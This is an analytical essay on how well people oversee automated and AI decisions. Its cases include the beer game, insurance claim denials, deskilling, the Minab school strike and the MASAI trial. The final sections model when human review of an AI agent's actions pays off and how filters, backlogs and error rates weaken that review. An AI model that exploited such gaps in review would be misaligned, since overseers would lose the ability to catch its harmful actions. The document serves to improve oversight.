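L is the sales a player expects, S is the stock she has, S′ is the level she is aiming for and Q is the beer she has ordered but not received. α is the fraction of the gap she tries to close each week, and β is the fraction of the beer on its way that she takes into account. An order can't fall below zero. The average β was 0.34, so players typically behaved as if about two-thirds of the beer on its way did not exist.

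Suppose a shop has 8 cases in stock, wants 20, and waits three weeks for deliveries, selling nothing meanwhile. Each week the manager tries to close the whole gap. If she counts all the cases already on order, she will order 12 once. If she ignores them, she will order 12 in each of the three weeks and end up with 44. If she counts a third of them, she will order 12, 8 and about 5, and end up with 33.

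The tenfold difference probably exaggerates how badly people played given what they could have known, because Sterman tuned the benchmark rule to the game's exact demand pattern. But the rule was simply to order enough each week to close the whole gap between actual and target stock, counting all the beer already on order. The games he excluded for bookkeeping errors also tended to be slightly worse than those he kept.

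After the game, players sketched what they thought customers had bought. Most drew demand rising steeply and then collapsing, and some didn't believe the real figures. The players had caused most of the swings, but they saw the results weeks later, mixed with the effects of everyone else's orders, so they blamed the customers. A player who blames customers will try to forecast demand better next time, which won't help much if she still forgets what she has already ordered.

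More practice doesn't necessarily correct this. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had people manage a simulated new product several times. Average scores improved, but players learned little about how the market worked, and complicated feedback between their decisions and the market hurt their performance as much as before.

### Do longer delays do more harm?

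The beer game combines several difficulties, so it can't show how much of the trouble comes from delay. Özgün and Barlas (2012) tested these difficulties separately in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*. In their game, 24 engineering students ran a T-shirt factory and tried to bring its stock to 200. Eight faced delays of 2 to 11 days between a decision and its effect, eight faced uneven responses to their decisions, and eight faced a loop in which sales and production drove each other.

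Only delay made people play worse, even after Özgün and Barlas subtracted the losses no player could have avoided. The length of the delay had no clear effect on its own, and longer delays hurt mainly when a decision's whole effect arrived late and within a short time. When part of the effect showed up immediately, players could see which way things were moving and adjust. After eight rounds of the harder versions of the game, students in the other two groups had improved at the simple version, while the delay group showed no significant improvement.

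Eight people is a very small group, and other results on the length of delays are mixed. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, could not show that the length of delays made any difference. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004), in *Supply Chain Decision Making*, found that shorter order and delivery cycles helped in a version of the beer game. Showing every player what customers were buying helped only with some patterns of demand. When demand kept changing, the extra figures could distract players from the orders in front of them.

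Delay can also change which options people choose. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed participants, including experienced managers, towards strategies with quick returns, even when slower ones paid better. The managers also held on to their prior beliefs more firmly, so they did worse than other participants when the simulation didn't work as they expected.

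*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a conference abstract on a similar simulated firm, reports that noise hurt learning only when delays were short. A likely reason is that people with long delays learned too little for noise to make much difference. If so, an office that reduces the noise in its error reports but still delivers them six months late should expect little improvement.

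### The errors that nobody reports

Suppose a reviewer at a health insurer denies 10,000 claims in a year, and 1,000 of the denials are wrong. Patients appeal 20 of the 10,000 denials (0.2%), and 16 of the appeals (80%) succeed, so the reviewer sees 16 reversals. If each reversal corrects a real mistake, the reviewer never learns that the other 984 wrong denials were mistakes. These numbers are illustrative.

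In this example, 10% of the reviewer's denials are wrong, but she could misjudge that rate in either direction from this record. She might divide 16 by 10,000 and conclude that she is wrong 0.16% of the time, or notice that she lost 80% of appeals and conclude that most of her denials are wrong. The appeals contain some information, because a patient with a wrongly denied claim is about 36 times as likely to appeal as one with a rightly denied claim (1.6% against 0.04%). But nobody can calculate the error rate from the appeals without knowing those two percentages.

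Appeal rates vary widely between groups of patients. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, appealed about 0.2% of denied in-network claims in 2021, and that insurers reversed 41% of the appealed denials. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public programme for older and disabled people, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

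The example therefore combines an appeal rate like the marketplace's with a reversal rate like Medicare Advantage's. The marketplace figures give about 8 reversals for every 10,000 denials, and the Medicare Advantage figures give about 956. Marketplace claims are mostly for care the patient has already received, while a patient refused advance approval may be waiting for an operation and so has a stronger reason to appeal.

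A reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the reviewer decided badly. Doctors often send new records with an appeal, so a denial that was reasonable on the original file can be wrong on the fuller one. A patient may also lose an appeal despite being right.

A random audit avoids most of these problems. If a second doctor carefully examined a random 200 of the 10,000 denials, she would expect to find about 20 errors, and the insurer could estimate the true error rate at between roughly 6% and 14%. The reviewer would also learn about patients who never appeal. If most patients who appeal had expensive surgery, a reviewer who saw only reversals would learn to be careful with surgery but wouldn't change how she handles blood tests.

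### What approving and rejecting reveal

An error comes to light only if somebody has both a reason and a way to report it. A loan officer finds out about a bad approval when the borrower defaults, but she doesn't hear again from an applicant she wrongly turned down. In claims review, a patient may appeal a wrong denial but has no reason to complain when the insurer pays a claim it should have refused.

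One-sided feedback can change how strict a reviewer is. A loan officer who hears about every default but never about a lost customer only gets reasons to be stricter. As she becomes stricter, defaults fall, which looks like success, and the figures don't include the good borrowers she turns away.

A bank can get the missing information by approving some applicants it would normally reject. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 3, so the bank breaks even when 75% of borrowers repay. Suppose it thinks that applicants just below its cut-off repay 70% of the time. It would expect to lose 20 units by lending to 100 of them. If 80% actually repay, the trial makes 20 units instead, and the bank has been giving up 200 units for every 1,000 such applicants it rejects. Seeing 80 of 100 loans repaid would be fairly strong evidence against the 70% estimate, but it wouldn't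 settle whether the group's repayment rate is above 75%.

Trials like this suit small loans. A hospital couldn't ignore a random sample of suspicious scans to see what happened to the patients, though it could recheck a sample of the scans it had cleared.

### Quick feedback on the wrong thing

Reviewers often get plenty of feedback unrelated to results. A screen can show a clerk how many invoices she has handled this hour and how often she agreed with the software. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna tracked how quickly its doctors handled cases.

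Agreement with the software is a bad measure of a reviewer whose job is to catch its mistakes. Suppose the software is right about 900 of 1,000 invoices. One clerk accepts every decision, so she agrees with the software 100% of the time and is right 90% of the time. A second clerk corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly overrides 20 correct decisions. She is right 94% of the time but agrees with the software only 92% of the time, so a manager who ranks clerks by agreement will rank her below the first clerk.

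Clerks get their speed and agreement figures immediately, and each figure relates to a single case and is unaffected by luck. They learn that they missed a forgery months later, if at all. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, clerks in such an office can easily learn to agree quickly but will struggle to learn to spot forgeries. A manager who wants to use agreement at all could have each disagreement checked again, and score the clerk only on cases where somebody has established the right answer.

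Feedback on results, combined with payment, helped Shaw and Nave's participants tell good advice from bad, but the form of the feedback matters. Caruso and colleagues found that people were even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. A report that showed the clerk's losses in money, instead of a count of right and wrong answers, would move her criterion closer to where the office wants it.

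### Skills that fade or never form

People also learn by doing the work, and Bainbridge warned that automation can take that practice away. A colonoscopy study offers some evidence of this in medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the video as she works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether using such a system changes how well doctors perform without it. They note that AI might train doctors or let their skills decay.

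A study at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were still about 31% lower, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher.

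The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the earlier months and 1,382, including those with AI, in the later ones, and the heavier workload could have made doctors less thorough. Doctors using AI in the later months found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Because AI usually raises detection, this is weak evidence of a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, though doctors who had become less watchful might also do worse with AI.

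The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the study covered only one AI system and 19 very experienced doctors. Three months is a short time for such people to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark something, a habit of attention that is perhaps easier to reverse. Regular sessions without AI could help in either case, and would also let a hospital check whether its doctors' unaided detection was falling.

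*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), reports a randomised experiment on people who were still learning. Fifty-two programmers, most of them junior, completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

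The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to review an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. An error message comes close to ideal feedback because it is fast, clear and tied to a particular line. An assistant that writes working code removes that feedback.

With 26 people in each group, the result is compatible with a loss of about 4 to 30 percentage points. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it doesn't show what people would remember after months of work. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score much better than those who had it write everything, but the programmers chose how to use it, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

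Losing a skill matters less when the machine is reliable and always available, as calculators are for long division. It matters more for a reviewer, who needs that skill in order to notice when the machine is wrong.

### Rare disasters and changing systems

A programmer who has approved 3,000 commands from an AI agent without any harm can be fairly confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 are disastrous. If the rate were one in 1,000, she would still have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 safely. At 100 commands a day, that rate would mean a disaster about every two working weeks.

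Until a disaster happens, she also benefits from carelessness, because each command she approves without reading turns out fine and saves her a few seconds. This feedback is prompt and accurate, but she learns from it to stop reading the commands.

Organisations can create some of the missing experience artificially. Nuclear operators practise accidents in simulators, and an office could plant harmless forgeries among the clerk's invoices and tell her straight away when she misses one. This trains people for the faults that somebody anticipated. Planting forgeries too often could also make her expect more of them than there are and stop too many genuine invoices. Bursts of frequent targets similarly raised false alarms in the experiments on rare errors.

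Experience also loses value when the system changes. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, so the signs they had learned in other fires no longer applied. Software can change much more often than buildings. If the supplier updates the payment software every three months and frauds take four months to surface, the clerk will no longer be using the version that made a mistake by the time she learns of it.

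The office could keep a file of old invoices with known answers and run each new version on them before the clerk uses it. Within an hour, she could have a list of the old mistakes that the new version still makes and the new ones it introduces. The file can't contain a type of fraud that nobody has caught yet. Waiting for real results would be safer, but it would take four months.

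## Three field cases: insurance claims, military targeting and breast screening

In real work, imposed speed, abstraction and distance usually occur together. When a hurried reviewer who sees only a summary makes a bad decision, it is hard to tell which condition was responsible. One way to find out is the counterfactual test, in which we consider whether she would have decided differently if one condition were removed and everything else stayed the same.

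Suppose the clerk pays a forged invoice after looking for ten seconds at a screen that shows "matched". She would still have paid it after ten minutes with the same screen, but if she had spent those ten seconds with the delivery note as well, she would probably have noticed that the goods never arrived. Although she was also rushed, only the abstraction made a difference.

### Cigna's one-second denials

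Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, handles some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A program checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on Cigna's list of those it accepts for the diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records from 2022 and found that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

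Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. (They can still leave a patient with the bill.)

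Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, defended it differently. He told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, and that the list lets Cigna cheaply refuse claims it has a right to refuse. If the list is right, having a doctor read each file adds little except cost. The records include the number of denials but not the number of mistakes, so we can't tell from them whether he is right.

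The insurance reviews combined abstraction, speed and distance from outcomes. The doctors saw a mismatch between two codes, worked very fast, and bore none of the consequences of a wrong denial. They also received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which suggests some pressure to work quickly, although the 1.2 seconds per case may partly reflect how little there was to read. Denial was the default in practice because the program had already proposed it and the doctor only had to sign the batch.

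More time alone would have changed very little, because the doctors would still have seen only two mismatched codes.

Opening the file might have helped, but one patient's case suggests it wouldn't always have been enough. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

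The second doctor's letter referred to the patient's records, so by then the main obstacle was the rule the doctor applied, or perhaps an employee's reluctance to overrule the company. But van Terheyden was unusually persistent. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal these denials, and appeals provide feedback only on the cases patients choose to contest.

If Cigna had required its doctors to read every file, it would probably have paid many other patients' claims without review, including for some tests they didn't need. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and then a doctor review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a certain nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A full review would therefore cost more than it saved, and Cigna had until then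 paid for the test without any review.

Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a proposed class action to continue. The patients argued that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and that Cigna had left that decision to an algorithm. At that stage, a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked or how many denials were wrong.

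### A school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. The local prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April, after Iranian state media had reported 168. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. The counts based on names are at the lower end of this range.

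The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. News outlets reported that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces were probably responsible. President Trump said in June that he didn't think so, but in July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause.

The Pentagon had still not published its full inquiry on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays that report and adds that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. Lawmakers had been demanding the findings since at least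 July, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Most of what is known about the decision therefore comes from unnamed officials.

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and given three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's target records, still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly used that record to set the coordinates for the strike without checking whether it was current.

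A US official told the Associated Press for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding didn't spread widely enough among military and intelligence staff. The people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times on why the building's record was out of date. The analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Officials reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the record.

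The system as a whole contained the right answer, but the officers who needed it couldn't see it. This was a failure of observability as well as abstraction. The label "military" made a school look the same as a barracks and didn't show that an analyst had disputed the classification.

The officers did have one sign of trouble. Three sources told CNN that the databases displayed warnings that information about Iranian targets was badly out of date and needed checking before use, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

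CNN's sources also described time pressure, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts first updated the records of the most threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority records, including the one for the school, were still unchecked when the strikes began.

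### Would more time have saved the school?

The record was already wrong in 2020 and 2024, so the pressure of those last weeks can't have caused the error. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. If earlier reviewers had more time and still approved the building as a target, reviewers given extra time in February might only have checked the same old record again.

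In February, however, commanders had warnings. If they had obeyed them, somebody would have had to look at new images before approving the strike. A satellite picture from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the school yard, so a new check would probably have exposed the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) reports that military experts said a target identified as a school would have come off the list.

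Linking the analyst's note to the target record would probably have saved the school too, even with no extra time. Suppose the link would have had a 90% chance of preventing the strike, and obeying the warnings an 80% chance. These figures can add up to 170% because the strike needed both failures. It therefore makes little sense to divide the disaster into a percentage caused by haste and a percentage caused by the database.

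In the database, a validated target stayed valid by default until somebody changed the record. The laws of war set the opposite default. As Just Security explains, if there is doubt about a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, anyone planning an attack must presume it is civilian. An expiry date would bring the database closer to the law by removing any target whose record nobody had confirmed in, say, two years. Commanders could still override the expiry date, but they would have to restore the target themselves instead of ignoring an alert.

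The role of staffing is harder to judge. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had about 166 people working to reduce civilian harm under the previous administration. Current and former staff told ProPublica that cuts under Hegseth had removed about 90% of that effort by the time of the strike. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the main civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its updates to "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places.

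One former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of these changes. But Bryant also said the lists were known to be out of date while he worked there, and the school had been missing from the target record for years before the cuts. A larger team might not have reached Minab in time, and staff from the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether it would have prevented the deaths in Iran.

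Staff shortages also began long before Hegseth. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI into intelligence work, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

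Distance from the outcome may matter most for the next strike. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from the people involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. As of early July, no one had asked the DIA to carry out the detailed review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review and that the delay came from failures going back years. Either way, commanders went months without feedback that might have helped them.

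### What part did Maven play?

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps officers plan strikes. Albergotti reports that it cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets.

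*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reported roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, which is about 460 a day.

The case against Maven has become stronger since the spring. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list over decades, and said that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. In October, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Both accounts could be true if Maven read the old DIA record and recommended a building that was already on the list.

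In that case the software may have made an existing error more convincing. Just Security suggests that an old classification could have gained "a false aura of analytical confidence" by passing through an AI system. This is plausible, and would be a form of automation bias. To show that it happened, investigators would need evidence that officers trusted the entry more because Maven had recommended it, and nobody has made such evidence public.

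David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, the officer may not have exercised any judgement, since accepting a recommendation without examining it also counts as making the final decision.

Defenders of AI targeting argue that it could have improved the officers' judgement. Albergotti says AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare old and new satellite images in fine detail and search far more public information than an analyst can. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts also want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps and pass discrepancies to a person.

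That is a good argument for building such a check, but a weaker defence of Maven as commanders used it in February, when the system seems either not to have compared the images or not to have got the result to anyone who acted on it. The time Maven saves could also improve judgement if officers spent it on checking, but the accounts from CNN's sources suggest that the pressure to supply targets left none of it for that.

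Maven might also have contributed just by increasing the number of targets an air force could strike, even if no officer trusted it too much. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is disastrously wrong and nobody rechecks any of them. An air force that strikes 1,000 targets will make one such mistake on average, and one that strikes 5,500 will make five or six, although the error rate per strike is the same.

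With fewer targets, commanders might have kept to high-priority ones whose records analysts had already updated. But this school might still have been hit. The New York Times reports that Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority in the war, while the DIA had historically paid more attention to other things. A naval base with an old record could therefore have been high on even a short list.

Crootof, a law professor, thinks that blaming the technology would be a mistake and that the Pentagon needs to repair how it chooses targets. She also warns that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further. This kind of error can happen without AI. The US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map. But a faster system makes it more urgent to fix the records.

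### Fewer readings and more cancers found

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. Because the researchers tried both methods, their results can be compared directly, without imagining what would have happened under one of them.

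In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, on higher-risk images, marks showing where the software had found something suspicious. They decided whom to recall for more tests, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

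Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the full detection results in 2025. In 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the results for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening.

| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
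| False alarms | 1.5% of women | 1.4% of women |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. At 50 readings an hour, the saving is about 970 hours of work.

The interval cancers are the best check on what the radiologists missed, although some grow so fast that nobody could have seen them earlier. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met that standard. The difference could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

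Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, and finding them early could still help. Others might never have caused harm. Later rounds of screening should help to show how many were of each kind.

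The trial saved reading time by removing the second reading for scans that the software rated unlikely to show cancer, and it did not require radiologists to read faster. Scans with the highest scores still got two readings. Radiologists also saw the whole mammogram, so the score added to the evidence rather than replacing it. The trial is good evidence that a service can safely cut its total reading time, but not that a radiologist can safely spend half as long on each scan.

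In both groups, the default was not to recall a woman unless a radiologist found a reason to. Less searching usually means that fewer women are recalled, but the trial reduced searching mostly where cancer was least likely.

The score may also have reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. Suppose 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, and 7 of them are among the 100 with the highest scores. A radiologist reading those 100 scans can expect about one cancer in 14, instead of one in 125, and has good reason to lower her threshold for recall. We can't tell from the trial how much this mattered, because every woman in the AI group got the scores, the marks and the new division of readings together. A third group with AI marks and two readings for everyone would have helped to separate their effects.

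PxDx and MASAI both used software to decide which cases deserved a doctor's attention. In MASAI, a second radiologist read the mammograms that the software flagged, whereas at Cigna, according to its former doctors, a doctor just signed the denials for flagged claims. The MASAI researchers also followed up the women whom the radiologists had cleared, while Cigna heard about wrong denials mainly from the few patients who appealed.

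MASAI tested one AI product in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. A service with less skilled readers might lose more by dropping the second reading but also gain more from the software's marks, so it is hard to guess whether its results would be better or worse than MASAI's.

### What one case can prove

If CNN's sources are right, a database warning and a human approval were both in place before the Minab strike and failed to prevent it. This one case would be enough to show that the two safeguards do not guarantee that a disastrous strike will be prevented.

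The story of the school doesn't show how often such failures happen, and it would be the same whether or not rechecking targets made them less likely. Suppose commanders bypassed the warning for 500 targets and 5 turned out to be civilian buildings, while analysts rechecked another 500 and let 1 civilian building through. Bypassing the warning would then have made a disaster five times as likely. But if the analysts had also let 5 through, the recheck would have been useless.

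Famous cases are also a biased sample. Minab drew attention because so many children died. A commander who bypassed the same warning and hit a real barracks would have made just as bad a decision, given what he could have known, but no journalist would have reason to reconstruct it. Studies of many incidents reduce this bias, but they still leave out decisions that ended well. Crootof cites researchers who examined more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Their finding is much better evidence than Minab alone that checking what a target is deserves a large share of the effort.

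A trial has the opposite limitation. MASAI shows how AI affected the rate of interval cancers when Swedish radiologists used it, but not what would have happened without AI to any one of the 82 women in the AI group who had such a cancer. Two radiologists might have caught some of those cancers, while a single radiologist with AI caught other cancers that two would have missed. Someone investigating one woman's missed cancer would still have to review her scan and ask what the radiologist saw.

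The Pentagon could similarly turn its case into a study by working backwards from its records. Its databases should show which targets carried a warning on 28 February, which of those were rechecked by analysts and which were approved by commanders without a check. Analysts could then take a random sample from each group, including strikes that nobody has complained about, and check the records against current images to see how many were wrong.

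## How much human review is worth paying for

Cigna would have spent more on fully reviewing each claim for the nerve test than it saved by refusing one. That comparison leaves out what patients lose when their claims are wrongly refused. But every organisation that employs people to check a machine makes a similar comparison, if only when deciding how many people to hire.

Reviewing an item pays when

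p × d × L > T + D + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance the item is bad, d is the chance the reviewer notices, and L is the loss she avoids by stopping it. On the right, T is the cost of her time, D is the cost of the delay, f is the chance she stops a good item, and F is the cost of that mistake.

Suppose 1% of an AI agent's actions would each do $500 of harm, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each action recognises 60% of the harmful ones. Each review then prevents $3 of harm on average. The reviewer's time costs $1, the delay costs 20 cents, and a 5% chance of stopping a harmless action, which costs $10, adds about 50 cents. The total is about $1.70, so the review is worth its cost. If the developers halve the agent's error rate, an equally accurate reviewer prevents only $1.50 of harm per review, which is less than the review costs.

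### A thousand actions and one hour

The chance of detection also depends on how many items the reviewer has to check. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and she has one hour to review them. If she checks them all, she has 3.6 seconds for each action. If she recognises 10% of the harmful ones at that speed, she catches one.

Suppose a software filter picks out 60 actions, including 7 of the 10 harmful ones. She has a minute for each, and if she detects 60% of the harmful ones she sees, she catches 4.2 on average. The table shows how much this depends on the filter. The last column divides the $60 cost of her hour by the number of harms she catches, and leaves out delay and false alarms.

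| What she reviews | Harmful actions included | Harms caught | Smallest harm that justifies the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 | $60 |
| 60 from a good filter | 7 | 4.2 | $14 |
| 60 from a mediocre filter | 3 | 1.8 | $33 |
| 60 at random | 0.6 | 0.36 | $167 |

Filtering beats skimming everything only if the filter puts more than about 1.7 harmful actions in her pile of 60, nearly three times as many as chance would. That threshold assumes she catches 10% of harmful actions when she skims. If 3.6 seconds is too short even to read an action and she catches only 2%, she would catch more by spending the hour on 60 random actions than by skimming all 1,000.

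*The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, describes reviewers who start with the outputs with the lowest stated confidence. They can't do this if the tool gives no confidence levels. A tool's average score can also mislead them. The study reports that one model scored 93% across all the tasks tested but 32% on reconciling accounts, where it was about as accurate as a coin toss at judging whether a statement balanced. An office that relied on the 93% would have had people check too few reconciliations.

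Harmful actions that the filter misses are hard to find. In the example, the filter passes 940 actions a day, 3 of them harmful. If the reviewer spent six of her sixty minutes on a random sample of those 940, she would catch a harmful one about every 87 days.

### What a backlog does to checking

When work queues up, a minute spent on one item also delays everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to study teams that review AI drafts. If tasks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and each takes a person a time T, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is:

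λ E[T²] / (2(1 − λ E[T]))

Suppose a task arrives every 15 minutes on average and takes a person 10 minutes by hand. The average wait before she starts a task is 10 minutes. With AI, she spends 4 minutes reviewing a draft, but one draft in 50 has an error that she misses and that later takes 200 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls from 10 minutes to 8, but the average wait rises to 61 minutes. A manager who tracks only the average time per task would think the AI had helped. The wait rises because it depends on the square of each task's time, so a few very long repairs outweigh many small savings.

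In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer also responds to congestion by opening only the riskier drafts and spending less time even on those. In the agent example, if a backlog triples the cost of her minute to $3, reviewing an action is worth the cost only when its chance of being harmful is above about 1.2%, so she should let the average action through. They did not test the model on real reviewers, but it gives a reason to expect less checking when the machine is producing the most, even without fatigue or carelessness.

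### How much time an error rate deserves

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the same decision for one person checking one draft. A fraction q of drafts contain a mistake. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. A mistake costs R minutes to repair if she finds it and c minutes if she doesn't. Checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of

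q† = κ / (c − R)

and above that rate the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q/q†)

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85%.

| Drafts with a mistake | Best checking time | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked, improving it saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the finished work, because she cuts her checking to match. Making mistakes easier to find does improve the work. If highlighting the source halved κ, the share of mistakes that get through would also fall by about half.

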